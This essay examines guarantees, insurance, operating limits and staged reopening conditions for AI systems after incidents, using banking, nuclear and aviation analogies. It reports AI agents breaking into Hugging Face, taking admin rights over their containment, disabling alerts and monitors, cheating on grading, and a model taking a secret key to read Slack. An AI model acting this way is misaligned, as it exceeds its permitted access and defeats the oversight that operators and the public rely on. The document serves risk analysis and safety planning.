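The remaining option is supervision: the guarantor or a regulator sets rules and sends people to check that they are followed. Diamond and Dybvig left moral hazard out of their model, but they expected deposit insurance to need some bank regulation alongside it. They also noted that a failed bank's owners, directors and officers can still be punished when a guarantee protects its depositors. Similarly, a guarantee could compensate the hospital's patients and still let the AI developer's shareholders lose their money.

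Guarantees also change customers' incentives. A hospital that knows the developer will cover its losses may stop paying a pharmacist to check orders. Diamond and Dybvig note that if banks are rescued only when many fail together, each bank has a reason to take the same risk as the others. Similarly, hospitals that expect the government to step in only after a widespread failure may prefer whichever model everyone else uses, which would make such a failure more likely.

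### Runs that deposit insurance does not stop

The law professor Hilary Allen argues in *Digital Bank Holidays* (2024) that people expect too much of deposit insurance. Allen starts with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. American deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 of a customer's money at each bank, and many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were technology firms with far more than that. They withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it before noon on 10 March. Two days later, the government promised to protect all its depositors, whatever the size of their accounts.

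Unlimited insurance might have prevented that run, but Allen describes other runs that it would not prevent. After a cyberattack on one bank, customers of similar banks might withdraw their money because they feared losing access to it, even if they were sure of getting it back eventually. People could also spread false rumours, perhaps using generative AI, faster than officials could correct them. Even without any panic, software assistants that manage people's money might all move it at once to a bank with a better interest rate.

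In such cases, Allen says governments should be ready to limit withdrawals or, as a last resort, suspend banking transactions entirely. Cyprus and Greece restricted banking during the eurozone crisis but let people take limited amounts of cash from machines. Such restrictions cause hardship, because people need to pay rent and wages, and a rumour that they are coming can itself start a run. Allen's examples are mostly hypothetical, and deposit insurance has a good record against ordinary panics. But her point applies strongly to AI, because a hospital may leave an AI supplier for reasons that have little to do with money. For example, it may fear that a regulator will switch the model off tomorrow, and a promise of compensation would not help it operate on its patients.

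### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Ordinary insurers have long been unwilling to take on the risk of nuclear power, and AI developers now face the same problem. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to pay for harm to the public up to a limit and protects them from claims above it. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how the money would be raised.

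| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No set amount |

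The first three layers come to about $16.3 billion. The law limits owners' payments into the pool to $24.7 million a year for each reactor. At that rate the pool would take more than six years to pay in full, so victims of a very large accident might wait a long time.

The scheme paid quickly in its one serious test so far, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Insurers had money ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, who later returned several thousand dollars they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

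Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. According to media reports, the Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in public damage. If an accident at one American reactor did that much damage, about $74 billion would be above the limit. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor each year, the limit is worth about $740,000 a year to each reactor's owner. At one in 10,000, it is worth $7.4 million a year, several times the $1.1 million that the owner of a single-reactor site pays on average for the first layer of insurance.

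Experience cannot settle which figure is closer. By the arithmetic used earlier for clean test records, 95 reactors running for 40 years without such an accident would rule out only rates above about one per 1,300 reactor-years. The Congressional Research Service does not estimate the subsidy.

Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers, and that no accident has yet exceeded the first layer. Few power companies could pay $90 billion even if they were liable for it, so without the Act, victims might have to share the assets of one bankrupt company instead of drawing on the whole industry. But the industry says that nobody will build new American reactors without the limit. If so, the limit must be worth a good deal to the owners, probably because it leaves a real risk with somebody else.

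Two features of the scheme would suit AI well. It covers members of the public, who never chose to deal with the power company. It also gives each reactor owner a reason to care how well its competitors are run, because an accident at one reactor costs the owners of all the others. The Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether to change the scheme, taking into account what was known about nuclear safety and how much private insurance was available.

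The industry pool would be harder to copy. Five frontier developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to match what 95 reactors provide. A fault in methods they all use could also affect all five at once, so they would all be making claims on the pool when none could easily pay into it.

### Insurance and lawsuits for AI

All ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act covers the public instead. American insurers can now also exclude harm from generative AI, which no comparable scheme covers. A hospital may discover after an incident that its general policy doesn't cover the AI system and that it has no other insurance that does.

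Some firms have begun to sell specialised AI insurance. In April 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools perform badly. The policy pays only if the tool does worse than the insurer expected at the start, so a mistake alone is not enough for a claim. An insurer can measure this for a chatbot that used to give the right answer 95% of the time and now does so only 85% of the time. It is much less clear what level of password theft an insurer would expect.

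*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes that governments become the insurer of last resort for harms too large for any private insurer. Developers would have to buy the cover at a price based on a survey of experts about the risk each developer posed. The government would use the fees to help fund safety research. This deals with moral hazard better than a free guarantee would, if the experts can tell careful developers from careless ones. But the government would be promising, as Ireland did, to pay for losses of unknown size.

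Without insurance or a guarantee, people harmed by an AI system can sue, and American states have started to sue too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users.

California's case differs because it concerns what OpenAI's agents did to outsiders. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. The state argues that this created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to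 the public, and broke California's unfair competition law. The state also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It also pointed to the technical report it had published, the independent report it had commissioned and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they should not have. No court had tested the state's allegations when The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* described the case. But the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in.

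A lawsuit has weaknesses as a way of covering losses. OpenAI may be able to pay, but it has not agreed to, the court has yet to decide what the law covers, and the case could take years. California wants OpenAI to pay damages and, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), to give up any profits from the practices it objects to. Money paid to the state might not reach the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

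The case may do more to prevent future harm, because Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, and other developers will take note if he wins. But the complaint relies partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, and a developer that expects its incident reports to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to write fewer of them. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI has told the state too little already, and that a court can make it produce the rest. A law requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce the problem, since a company could not avoid a lawsuit by keeping quiet.

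### What a payment cannot repair

In the earlier example, the hospital should stop its system if the chance that the system is unsound is above 1%. If the developer guarantees to cover all losses above £1 million, the hospital can lose at most £1 million, and the threshold based on its own losses rises to 5%.

Having a pharmacist approve each order had the same effect on the threshold, but did so by reducing the harm. With the guarantee, the harm is still £5 million a day, and the developer pays for most of it. If the chance of a fault is 3%, the guaranteed hospital will keep running the system because that is better for the hospital, even though stopping it would be better overall.

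Compensation can pay for a patient's care after an overdose and may matter a great deal to the family, but it does not undo the injury. Very large harms may exceed what anyone can pay, so a promise to cover them means little.

A guarantee may not compensate the people who are harmed. The freight company's contract with the developer might entitle it to compensation, while the customers whose records leaked have no contract with either. A promise to compensate only the children who received Cutter's polio vaccine in 1955 would have left out most of the people the vaccine harmed, who were relatives and neighbours. A guarantee meant to cover the harm an AI system does should therefore cover anyone the system injures, as Price-Anderson does for reactors, even though this makes the guarantee much more expensive.

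### Operating limits

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank can also prevent runs without a guarantor, by announcing that it will stop paying after 25 early withdrawals. Patient depositors then know that enough money will remain for them, so they have no reason to withdraw early, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Operating limits on an AI system work similarly. They cap the harm the system can do, whether or not it is sound, by restricting its access, permissions, spending or scale.

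Suppose the hospital's system can place orders of up to £20,000 each, at a rate of up to 200 an hour, and staff would take five hours to notice a fault. A faulty system could waste 20,000 × 200 × 5, or £20 million. The hospital then limits the system to £2,000 an order and 25 orders an hour, and makes it stop automatically unless a member of staff checks its work every two hours. It can now waste at most 2,000 × 25 × 2, or £100,000. The hospital normally places about 200 orders a day, so these limits would seldom interfere with its ordering, and the hospital could set them without learning anything about the model.

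This calculation assumes that the limits hold. If there is a 5% chance that a faulty system gets past them and does all the damage it can, the expected loss from a fault is 95% of £100,000 plus 5% of £20 million, or about £1.1 million, of which £1 million comes from the chance that the limits fail. A second set of limits, which also fails 5% of the time and independently of the first, would reduce the expected loss to about £150,000. But if one administrator's password controls both sets, anyone who gets the password can remove both, and the second set adds almost no protection.

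OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the service meant to contain them, and later agents switched off alerts and removed a monitor. A limit is therefore unreliable if the AI system can change it. The hospital should enforce its spending limit in the pharmacy's own software or at its bank, using accounts that the AI system cannot reach. Instructing the model to spend no more than £2,000 is not enough, because that works only if the model obeys.

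A system can also stay within its limits and still cause harm. A spending limit won't stop it from ordering a £4 drug that kills a patient, so the hospital needs limits on doses too. A limit on each order does little without a limit on the total, because the system could split one large order into fifty small ones. A limit on each copy of the system also doesn't restrict the number of copies, so if 1,000 hospitals each cap their losses at £100,000, a fault in the shared weights could still cost £100 million in a few hours. No single hospital can prevent that, but the developer could bring the model back at a few hospitals at a time.

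People weaken limits too. After some quiet months, a manager may double the hourly rate because the old one held up the morning's orders, and then double it again. Staff who must approve hundreds of orders may start approving them unread. Sometimes a limit should be lifted, for instance when a train crash brings in eighty patients at once. Diamond and Dybvig found the same difficulty with their second remedy. If the number of people who really need their money varies from year to year, a bank that always stops at 25 will sometimes refuse people who need it. The hospital can decide beforehand who may lift a limit in an emergency, and have the old limit return automatically after a few hours.

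Operating limits also make insurance easier to sell. An insurer that cannot estimate how likely a system is to fail has no basis for pricing a possible loss of £20 million. If it has checked that the limits cap the loss at £100,000, it knows the most it can owe one hospital and can set aside that amount, even if it knows nothing about the model. It would still have to count how many of its customers use the same model.

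## Setting the conditions for reopening

Operating limits cap what the hospital can lose, but the hospital and the developer still have to decide when the system may run again. Since nobody can prove the model sound, they need conditions that people can check within weeks and that a sound system could meet.

### Five conditions

Investigators should have a tested explanation of what went wrong. Suppose they think the freight company's system took the password because it could not finish its task without one. They can give it two versions of the task, one that it can finish without a password and one that it can't, and leave a stray password within reach each time. If it takes the password in both, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The parties could waive this condition if they can remove the access that made the harm possible, since a system that cannot reach a file server can't break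 into one, whatever the explanation. Otherwise they risk repairing the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in early July.

Someone other than the developer should check the repair, with enough access to find a fault and nothing to lose by reporting it. The developer's testers may share its engineers' assumptions and, like them, know what each day of suspension costs the company. The hospital might accept the developer's own check if the system only books operating theatres.

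The hospital must also be able to stop the system again. It can test this with a drill, by switching the system off on an ordinary working morning, cancelling its passwords and seeing whether the pharmacy copes. Nobody should waive this condition, because it protects patients if the judgements behind the other conditions were mistaken.

The developer can start with strict limits on how many hospitals use the system and what permissions it has, then loosen them as evidence comes in. Without these limits, a mistaken reopening would put every patient at risk on the first day.

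Finally, before reopening, the parties should write down which events will trigger a new suspension, because once people depend on the system again, they will find it easy to explain away one odd event. Writing the triggers takes almost no effort, but triggers that are too sensitive will cause needless suspensions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS had responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that MCAS controlled. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that if nothing changed, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's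 lifetime of several decades. On that estimate, a crash in the few months before the new software arrived was unlikely. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

The FAA had a largely correct explanation after the first MAX crash, but its interim remedy depended on pilots diagnosing the problem within seconds while several alarms sounded. China grounded the plane on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

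The American grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months. Before the FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, Boeing had to rewrite MCAS so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one, acted only once each time the sensors detected a problem, and could never overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Airlines had to move some wiring, train their pilots in a simulator and make a test flight with each stored aircraft. Passenger flights resumed in December 2020.

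The European Union's regulator had previously relied mostly on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. For the MAX, it reviewed the flight controls itself, made its own test flights and approved the aircraft's return to service on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It required much the same changes as the FAA, but it also let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and temporarily barred the MAX from some high-precision landings. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

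A second regulator's judgement was worth having because the FAA had contributed to the problem. It had delegated much of the original certification to Boeing employees, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS. The European review also used much of Boeing's data, so it was not fully independent, but the European regulator could refuse approval without admitting an earlier mistake.

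On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, and somebody had closed it without its four bolts. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and, from 26 January, let each one return to service after it passed inspection. It also capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until quality improved.

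The 2019–2020 review seems to have fixed the fault it examined, because investigators have not blamed MCAS for any later crash. The missing bolts resulted from how Boeing built its aircraft, which good flight-control software could not prevent. A reopening decision therefore covers only the fault that investigators looked for, though people may easily assume it covers more. For a similar reason, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted evidence about how a developer works as well as about its model.

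The regulators also had an advantage that AI developers lack. MCAS followed a rule that engineers could read, and its dependence on a single sensor was obvious on inspection. AI developers cannot use such an inspection to confirm that a repair has removed a frontier model's tendency to steal passwords.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

After OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in new, more restricted environments. Staff then reviewed training runs, tests and other jobs one by one to decide which could resume, as OpenAI explained in August. They moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

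The company was reviewing jobs case by case and sorted them largely by what they could access. For two weeks, it also halted all reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, regardless of each run's merits.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a second, narrower suspension of any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Many jobs were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, kept some smaller experiments on hold, and released Astra on 3 September.

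OpenAI had set the trigger for tighter control long before. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates a model's hacking ability as critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra met this definition. In one assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

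OpenAI defined the security requirements for restarting its training runs only in the weeks after the incident. One was that a single compromised service must not be enough to give a model access to the internet. This is a sensible requirement, and perhaps nobody would have thought to write it in the spring. But a company whose largest training run is on hold has a reason to write a standard it can soon meet.

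OpenAI also judged whether it had met the conditions for releasing Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership decided, using an internal report. OpenAI published only a summary of that report because the details could help attackers. A safety and security committee supervised the review of the July incident, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped check what the agents had done. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US administration it would delay the release.

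The table compares the restart with the five conditions.

| Condition | What OpenAI had by 28 August | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tested explanation | A detailed account, supported by transcripts and some experiments | METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour and published on 26 August |
| Repair checked by others | Stronger isolation, which OpenAI attacked in its own tests | Mostly OpenAI's description |
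| Means to stop again | Staff on call and an automatic stop | Little before the automatic stop failed in September |
| Limits on exposure | Restricted network access; some jobs still on hold | Mostly OpenAI's description |
| Triggers for a new pause | The 30-minute rule | The rule, but not the alerts |

The explanation was good but incomplete. Training had rewarded some cheating, and agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. Yet OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. Removing impossible tasks from the test might not have stopped them.

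A convincing test would be to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and see whether it still breaks out. Astra's clean result on the honeypot test is some evidence of this kind, because OpenAI's training penalised cheating on other tasks. But Astra differs from the earlier models in many ways, any of which could explain the result.

The means to stop again was the weakest part, since the automatic stop failed only 23 days after the large run restarted. A drill in August might have revealed the fault while nothing depended on the stop.

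Monitoring is also a condition OpenAI has to keep meeting. It takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, so OpenAI needs about one extra machine for every five that run the model. Staff who need those machines for research will have a reason to ask for exceptions every week, so the company should decide in advance who may grant them.

### Astra's release under restrictions

OpenAI restricted what Astra would do more than who could use it. The public got the model with its full set of safeguards, while a small group of testers got access to its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to extend this access later to more security professionals through its Daybreak Blue programme. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers risky.

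A monitor also reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools, and can interrupt it. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. OpenAI says that when another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. It expects some of these interruptions to be mistakes. A hospital's ordering system would probably use the model this way, so a false alarm could leave an order half finished. The hospital would need to know which orders had gone through and have somebody ready to complete the rest.

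Outside groups tested Astra before its release, but some had little time. Apollo's test lasted three days, and the UK AI Security Institute did not have time to complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. In the institute's long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, which would make it harder for outsiders to monitor the model. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had seen such attacks succeed in its own assessments and gave Astra the more cautious rating, which suggests the company was not adjusting its findings to speed up the release.

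A buyer should also look beyond the total number of flags. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI also reports that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on the workplace chat app Slack. A hospital worried about a borrowed password should give the credential flags more weight than the overall improvement.

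### Published requirements as a checklist

A developer can adapt its reopening conditions from existing work rather than invent them during a crisis. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They listed hazardous states, such as an AI system acting faster than people can intervene, and wrote requirements for preventing each one, getting out of it, and recovering after losses. Several of these requirements specify what must happen before the system runs again, and they are easy to adapt to the hospital.

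| Before the system resumes | What the hospital could ask | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Audit what it did under inadequate safeguards, repair the harm, and validate the safeguards against the abilities it has shown | Would the new limits stop a system that can find and use stray passwords? | How much testing counts as validation |
| Change the design so that it cannot again act faster than its overseers | Can a pharmacist stop an order before the medicine leaves the shelf? | Which actions matter for safety |
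| Restore the ability to shut it down or undo its changes | Can today's operations go ahead without it? | How fast a shutdown has to be |
| If losses occurred because nobody could shut it down, remove whatever prevented that | Has the hospital replaced the old ordering system that it let lapse? | Whether the replacement is good enough |
| Redo any safety assessment that relied on tests or monitors the system had influenced | Did the model write or grade any of its own tests? | How much influence is too much |

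It is easy to underestimate how much the audit must cover. Changing a password does not necessarily cut off access, because software may keep using a credential it obtained earlier. Programs an agent started can also keep running after somebody stops the agent. The freight company would need to look for such credentials and programs before switching its system back on.

The requirements do not name anyone who decides whether the developer has met them. Carlucci and colleagues compared developers' published safety frameworks, system cards and legal duties, and found no named holder of the authority to pause or restrict a model, though they did find a named official who could allow temporary internal use before a full audit. They note that companies may have assigned this authority without saying so. OpenAI has since said publicly which teams must pause an activity after an unresolved alert,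 but a hospital should ask any developer for the name of the person who can pause or restrict its model.

The researchers did not quantify or rank the hazards on the list because they had no operational data to estimate how likely or severe each one was. They also warn that other analysts could reasonably produce a different list. A regulator could use the list to check that a developer has not missed an obvious hazard, but addressing every hazard on it would not show that the risk is acceptable.

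Meeting the conditions once is not enough. According to the researchers, controls can weaken even when everyone acts reasonably, as exceptions accumulate and staff remove alerts that have never caught anything. A new model can also make monitors obsolete immediately, because developers tuned them to the old one. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its technical report and recommends that companies continuously attack their controls with their own AI agents. More simply, the hospital could repeat its stop drill every three months and whenever the developer changes the model.

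### Japan's reactors after 2011

Japan had 54 nuclear reactors when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Operators shut down the others one after another rather than under a single order, many for routine inspections, and could not get agreement to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer and ran for just over a year. The government set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which introduced stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power in July 2013. It then reviewed the plants one by one, and the first reactor to pass restarted in August 2015.

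By 2026, Japanese operators had restarted 15 reactors, another 18 were operable but idle, and companies had given up on the rest (Japan Today, *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity*, 2026). No more restarts were due before April 2027, because none of the remaining plants had both passed the safety review and secured local consent.

No statute requires this consent, but in practice operators don't restart a reactor without it. TEPCO, which had run Fukushima Daiichi, also owned Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, one of the world's largest nuclear plants. Many residents opposed a restart there because of the company's record (El País, *Japón avanza con pies de plomo*, 2026). The national government offered to pay for all the evacuation routes, and TEPCO promised ¥100 billion for local businesses and jobs (*Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*, 2025). The governor approved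 the restart in November 2025, and one reactor started in January 2026 after almost 14 years.

Of these two offers, better evacuation routes reduce the harm an accident would do, so they belong among the conditions for reopening. Money for local jobs compensates people for accepting a risk but does not reduce it. Local consent still matters, because the people who would have to flee had little say when the plants were built. It has no close equivalent for AI, because the freight company's customers do not live in one prefecture and no governor can consent on their behalf.

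Another plant shows why reviewers need access to the original data. In January 2026, Chubu Electric Power disclosed that figures it had used in the safety review of its Hamaoka plant might have underestimated the earthquakes the plant could face. The company turned out to have falsified data, and in July the regulator announced that Chubu had also tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began. Chubu withdrew its application for two reactors in September, and its president and chairman announced their resignations, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). If the regulator had approved the plant on those figures, it would have checked Chubu's calculations but not the earthquake risk. An outside reviewer of an AI model has the same problem if the developer chooses which transcripts to hand over.

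### What delay costs

Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident and almost 9% in early 2026, El País reports. Power companies filled much of the gap by burning imported gas, coal and oil, which raised bills and pollution. The delay gave time to build better sea walls and find bad data, but part of it probably added very little safety, because a reactor that has passed its review doesn't become safer while it waits for a vote.

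The hospital can estimate whether another month of investigation would be worth its cost. On the earlier figures, the system brings £50,000 of benefit a day, and a 4% chance of £1 million of harm a day makes the expected harm £40,000. Running the system therefore gains £10,000 a day on average, and a 30-day delay costs £300,000. If investigators would use the month to find and repair half of the possible faults, the expected harm would fall by £20,000 a day, which would cover the cost of the delay after the system had run for 15 days.

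Now suppose operating limits cap the harm at £100,000 a day. The expected harm is then only £4,000 a day, so a 30-day delay costs 30 × £46,000, or £1.38 million. Halving the risk saves £2,000 a day, so the hospital would need 690 days to recover that cost. Once strong limits are in place, restarting the system under them while continuing to investigate usually makes more sense than waiting.

This argument fails if the limits might not hold, if the harm can't be measured in money, or if the work requires stopping the system. OpenAI, for example, had to rebuild the environment its models ran in and could not safely have used it in the meantime.

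### A worked schedule for a staged return

In a staged return, the developer reopens the system to a few users with few permissions, monitors it for a set time, and expands access only if nothing has triggered a stop. Anthropic did not do this with the public version of Fable 5, which came back worldwide on a single day. The schedule below is for a hypothetical case in which 1,000 hospitals use the same model and each places 200 orders a day.

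| Stage | Hospitals | What the system may do | Observation time | Orders observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Draft orders, which a pharmacist approves | 14 days | 28,000 |
| 2 | 50 | Place orders of up to £2,000 itself | 28 days | 280,000 |
| 3 | 250 | Also book operating theatres | 28 days | 1.4 million |
| 4 | 1,000 | The same, with regular reviews | No end date | 200,000 a day |

Each stage should last longer than it takes people to notice a mistake. If a hospital counts its stock once a month, a 14-day stage could end before anyone discovers that the system has been ordering the wrong gloves.

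The system should be stopped at every hospital at once if any copy uses a password that nobody gave it or interferes with its monitor, because every other copy has the same weights and may do the same. If one hospital stops sending monitoring records, it can suspend its own copy until somebody finds out why.

Dangerous orders need a numerical limit, because people make them too. Suppose staff working without the system make one dangerous error in 10,000 orders. An equally careful system would make about 2.8 in the first stage. If the hospitals stop the system at eight dangerous errors, they would stop an equally careful one less than 1% of the time, and one five times as error-prone as the staff about 97% of the time. But they would stop a system twice as error-prone only about 20% of the time. A lower limit would stop more bad systems but also more good ones, so the hospitals should choose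 the limit before they see any results.

Reopening in stages limits the damage if reopening turns out to be a mistake. With each hospital's loss capped at £100,000, a fault in the shared weights can cost £1 million in the first stage, compared with £100 million if all the hospitals reopened at once. However, a hospital that gets the system back only in stage 4 waits 70 days and gives up £3.5 million of benefit. Hospitals with a good fallback could reopen last.

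### Why a quiet first stage proves little

Suppose the model has a fault that makes one in a million of its orders lethal. It would still have a 97% chance of getting through the first trial stage without sending a lethal order. If investigators initially put the chance of such a fault at 10%, a first stage with no lethal orders would lower that only to about 9.7%. All three stages together would still miss the fault about 18% of the time, so completing them without a lethal order would leave a chance of roughly 2% that it exists. If it did exist, it would cause a lethal order about every five days once all 1,000 hospitals were connected.

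The MAX had roughly three fatal crashes per million flights before regulators grounded it. A trial of 10,000 flights with the original software would have had about a 97% chance of ending without a crash, so regulators could have learned very little from uneventful flights. They could rely on the repaired aircraft because they understood the fault and Boeing had changed the software.

Some faults also depend on scale. OpenAI's agents became dangerous partly because they found one another's notes, and a trial with ten agents might never have produced a message board. Trial conditions can hide faults too. A trial in which a pharmacist approves every order gives little evidence of what the system would do alone.

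The hospitals can learn more by creating the dangerous situation than by waiting for it. At each stage they could plant a stray password that opens nothing, give some copies of the model an order they cannot complete, and see whether any of them tries the password. They could also let two copies leave notes where each can find the other's. A model may recognise such traps, so a clean result would be limited evidence, but it would directly concern the fault that led to the suspension.

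If a trigger stops the system and the developer retrains it, the schedule should start again from stage 1. The model placed the 1.7 million orders in the first three stages before it was retrained, so they are evidence only about the old weights. Developers will object that this makes every small correction expensive. The hospitals could agree to a shorter first stage when only the surrounding software has changed, provided someone outside the company confirms that the weights are the same.

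## Regaining public confidence and checking that it is deserved

After the AI system returns in stages, the hospital's staff may still avoid it, or they may stop checking its orders within a week. Managers have to measure the staff's confidence to find out which is happening, but the usual measures often disagree.

### Four ways to measure confidence

Survey answers about AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys. When Pew Research Center (2026) let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did so, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In a poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), nearly everyone chose a side, and 42% called AI good for society. Every survey in Roser's comparison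 found more negative views than positive ones, so that overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

People may keep using AI without trusting it. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 51% of Americans used AI for research in March 2026, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% trusted AI-generated information most of the time, which had hardly changed. People can sensibly use a tool they distrust if they check its answers, and some, as O'Neill pointed out, have no alternative. The hospital's managers would learn less from continued use than from how often pharmacists change an order and whether they change wrong orders more often than right ones.

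Prices show what investors will risk. If a bank pays two percentage points more than the government for a one-year loan, and lenders expect to lose 60% of their money if it fails, the extra interest covers a 3.3% chance of failure. But if lenders expect a rescue, the extra interest mostly reflects their confidence in the rescuer. An AI developer's share price would be a poor guide to the safety of its models, because profits can rise while the models become more dangerous.

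An insurer also loses money if it is wrong. If it charges £20,000 a year for £1 million of cover, it presumably thinks the chance of a full claim is below 2%. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover, which the head of one specialist insurer said "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers also have few past claims to base a price on, as Business Standard's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains, so the lack of cover does not mean they think the models are unsafe.

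### American opinion before and after the incidents

A few pollsters asked the same question before and after the summer of 2026, when the US government suspended Fable 5 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and threaten humanity (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62% in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |
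| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | Over 900 million in February 2026 | Over 1 billion in late August, 1.2 billion by autumn |

The September figure in the first row comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opinion in that row soured mostly before the incidents. The second row, from CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, is flat. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the rise in the third row, which took the figure to its highest level since pollsters first asked the question in March. However, if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277 people, chance could easily produce a three-point difference. Both of those polls also came after the break-in.

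So the incidents had little visible effect on general opinion. Perhaps the people most likely to be alarmed were alarmed already. The questions are also about AI as a whole, so they could have missed a change in opinion about whether OpenAI can contain its agents. An effect in late July could have faded by September, or other news could have hidden it.

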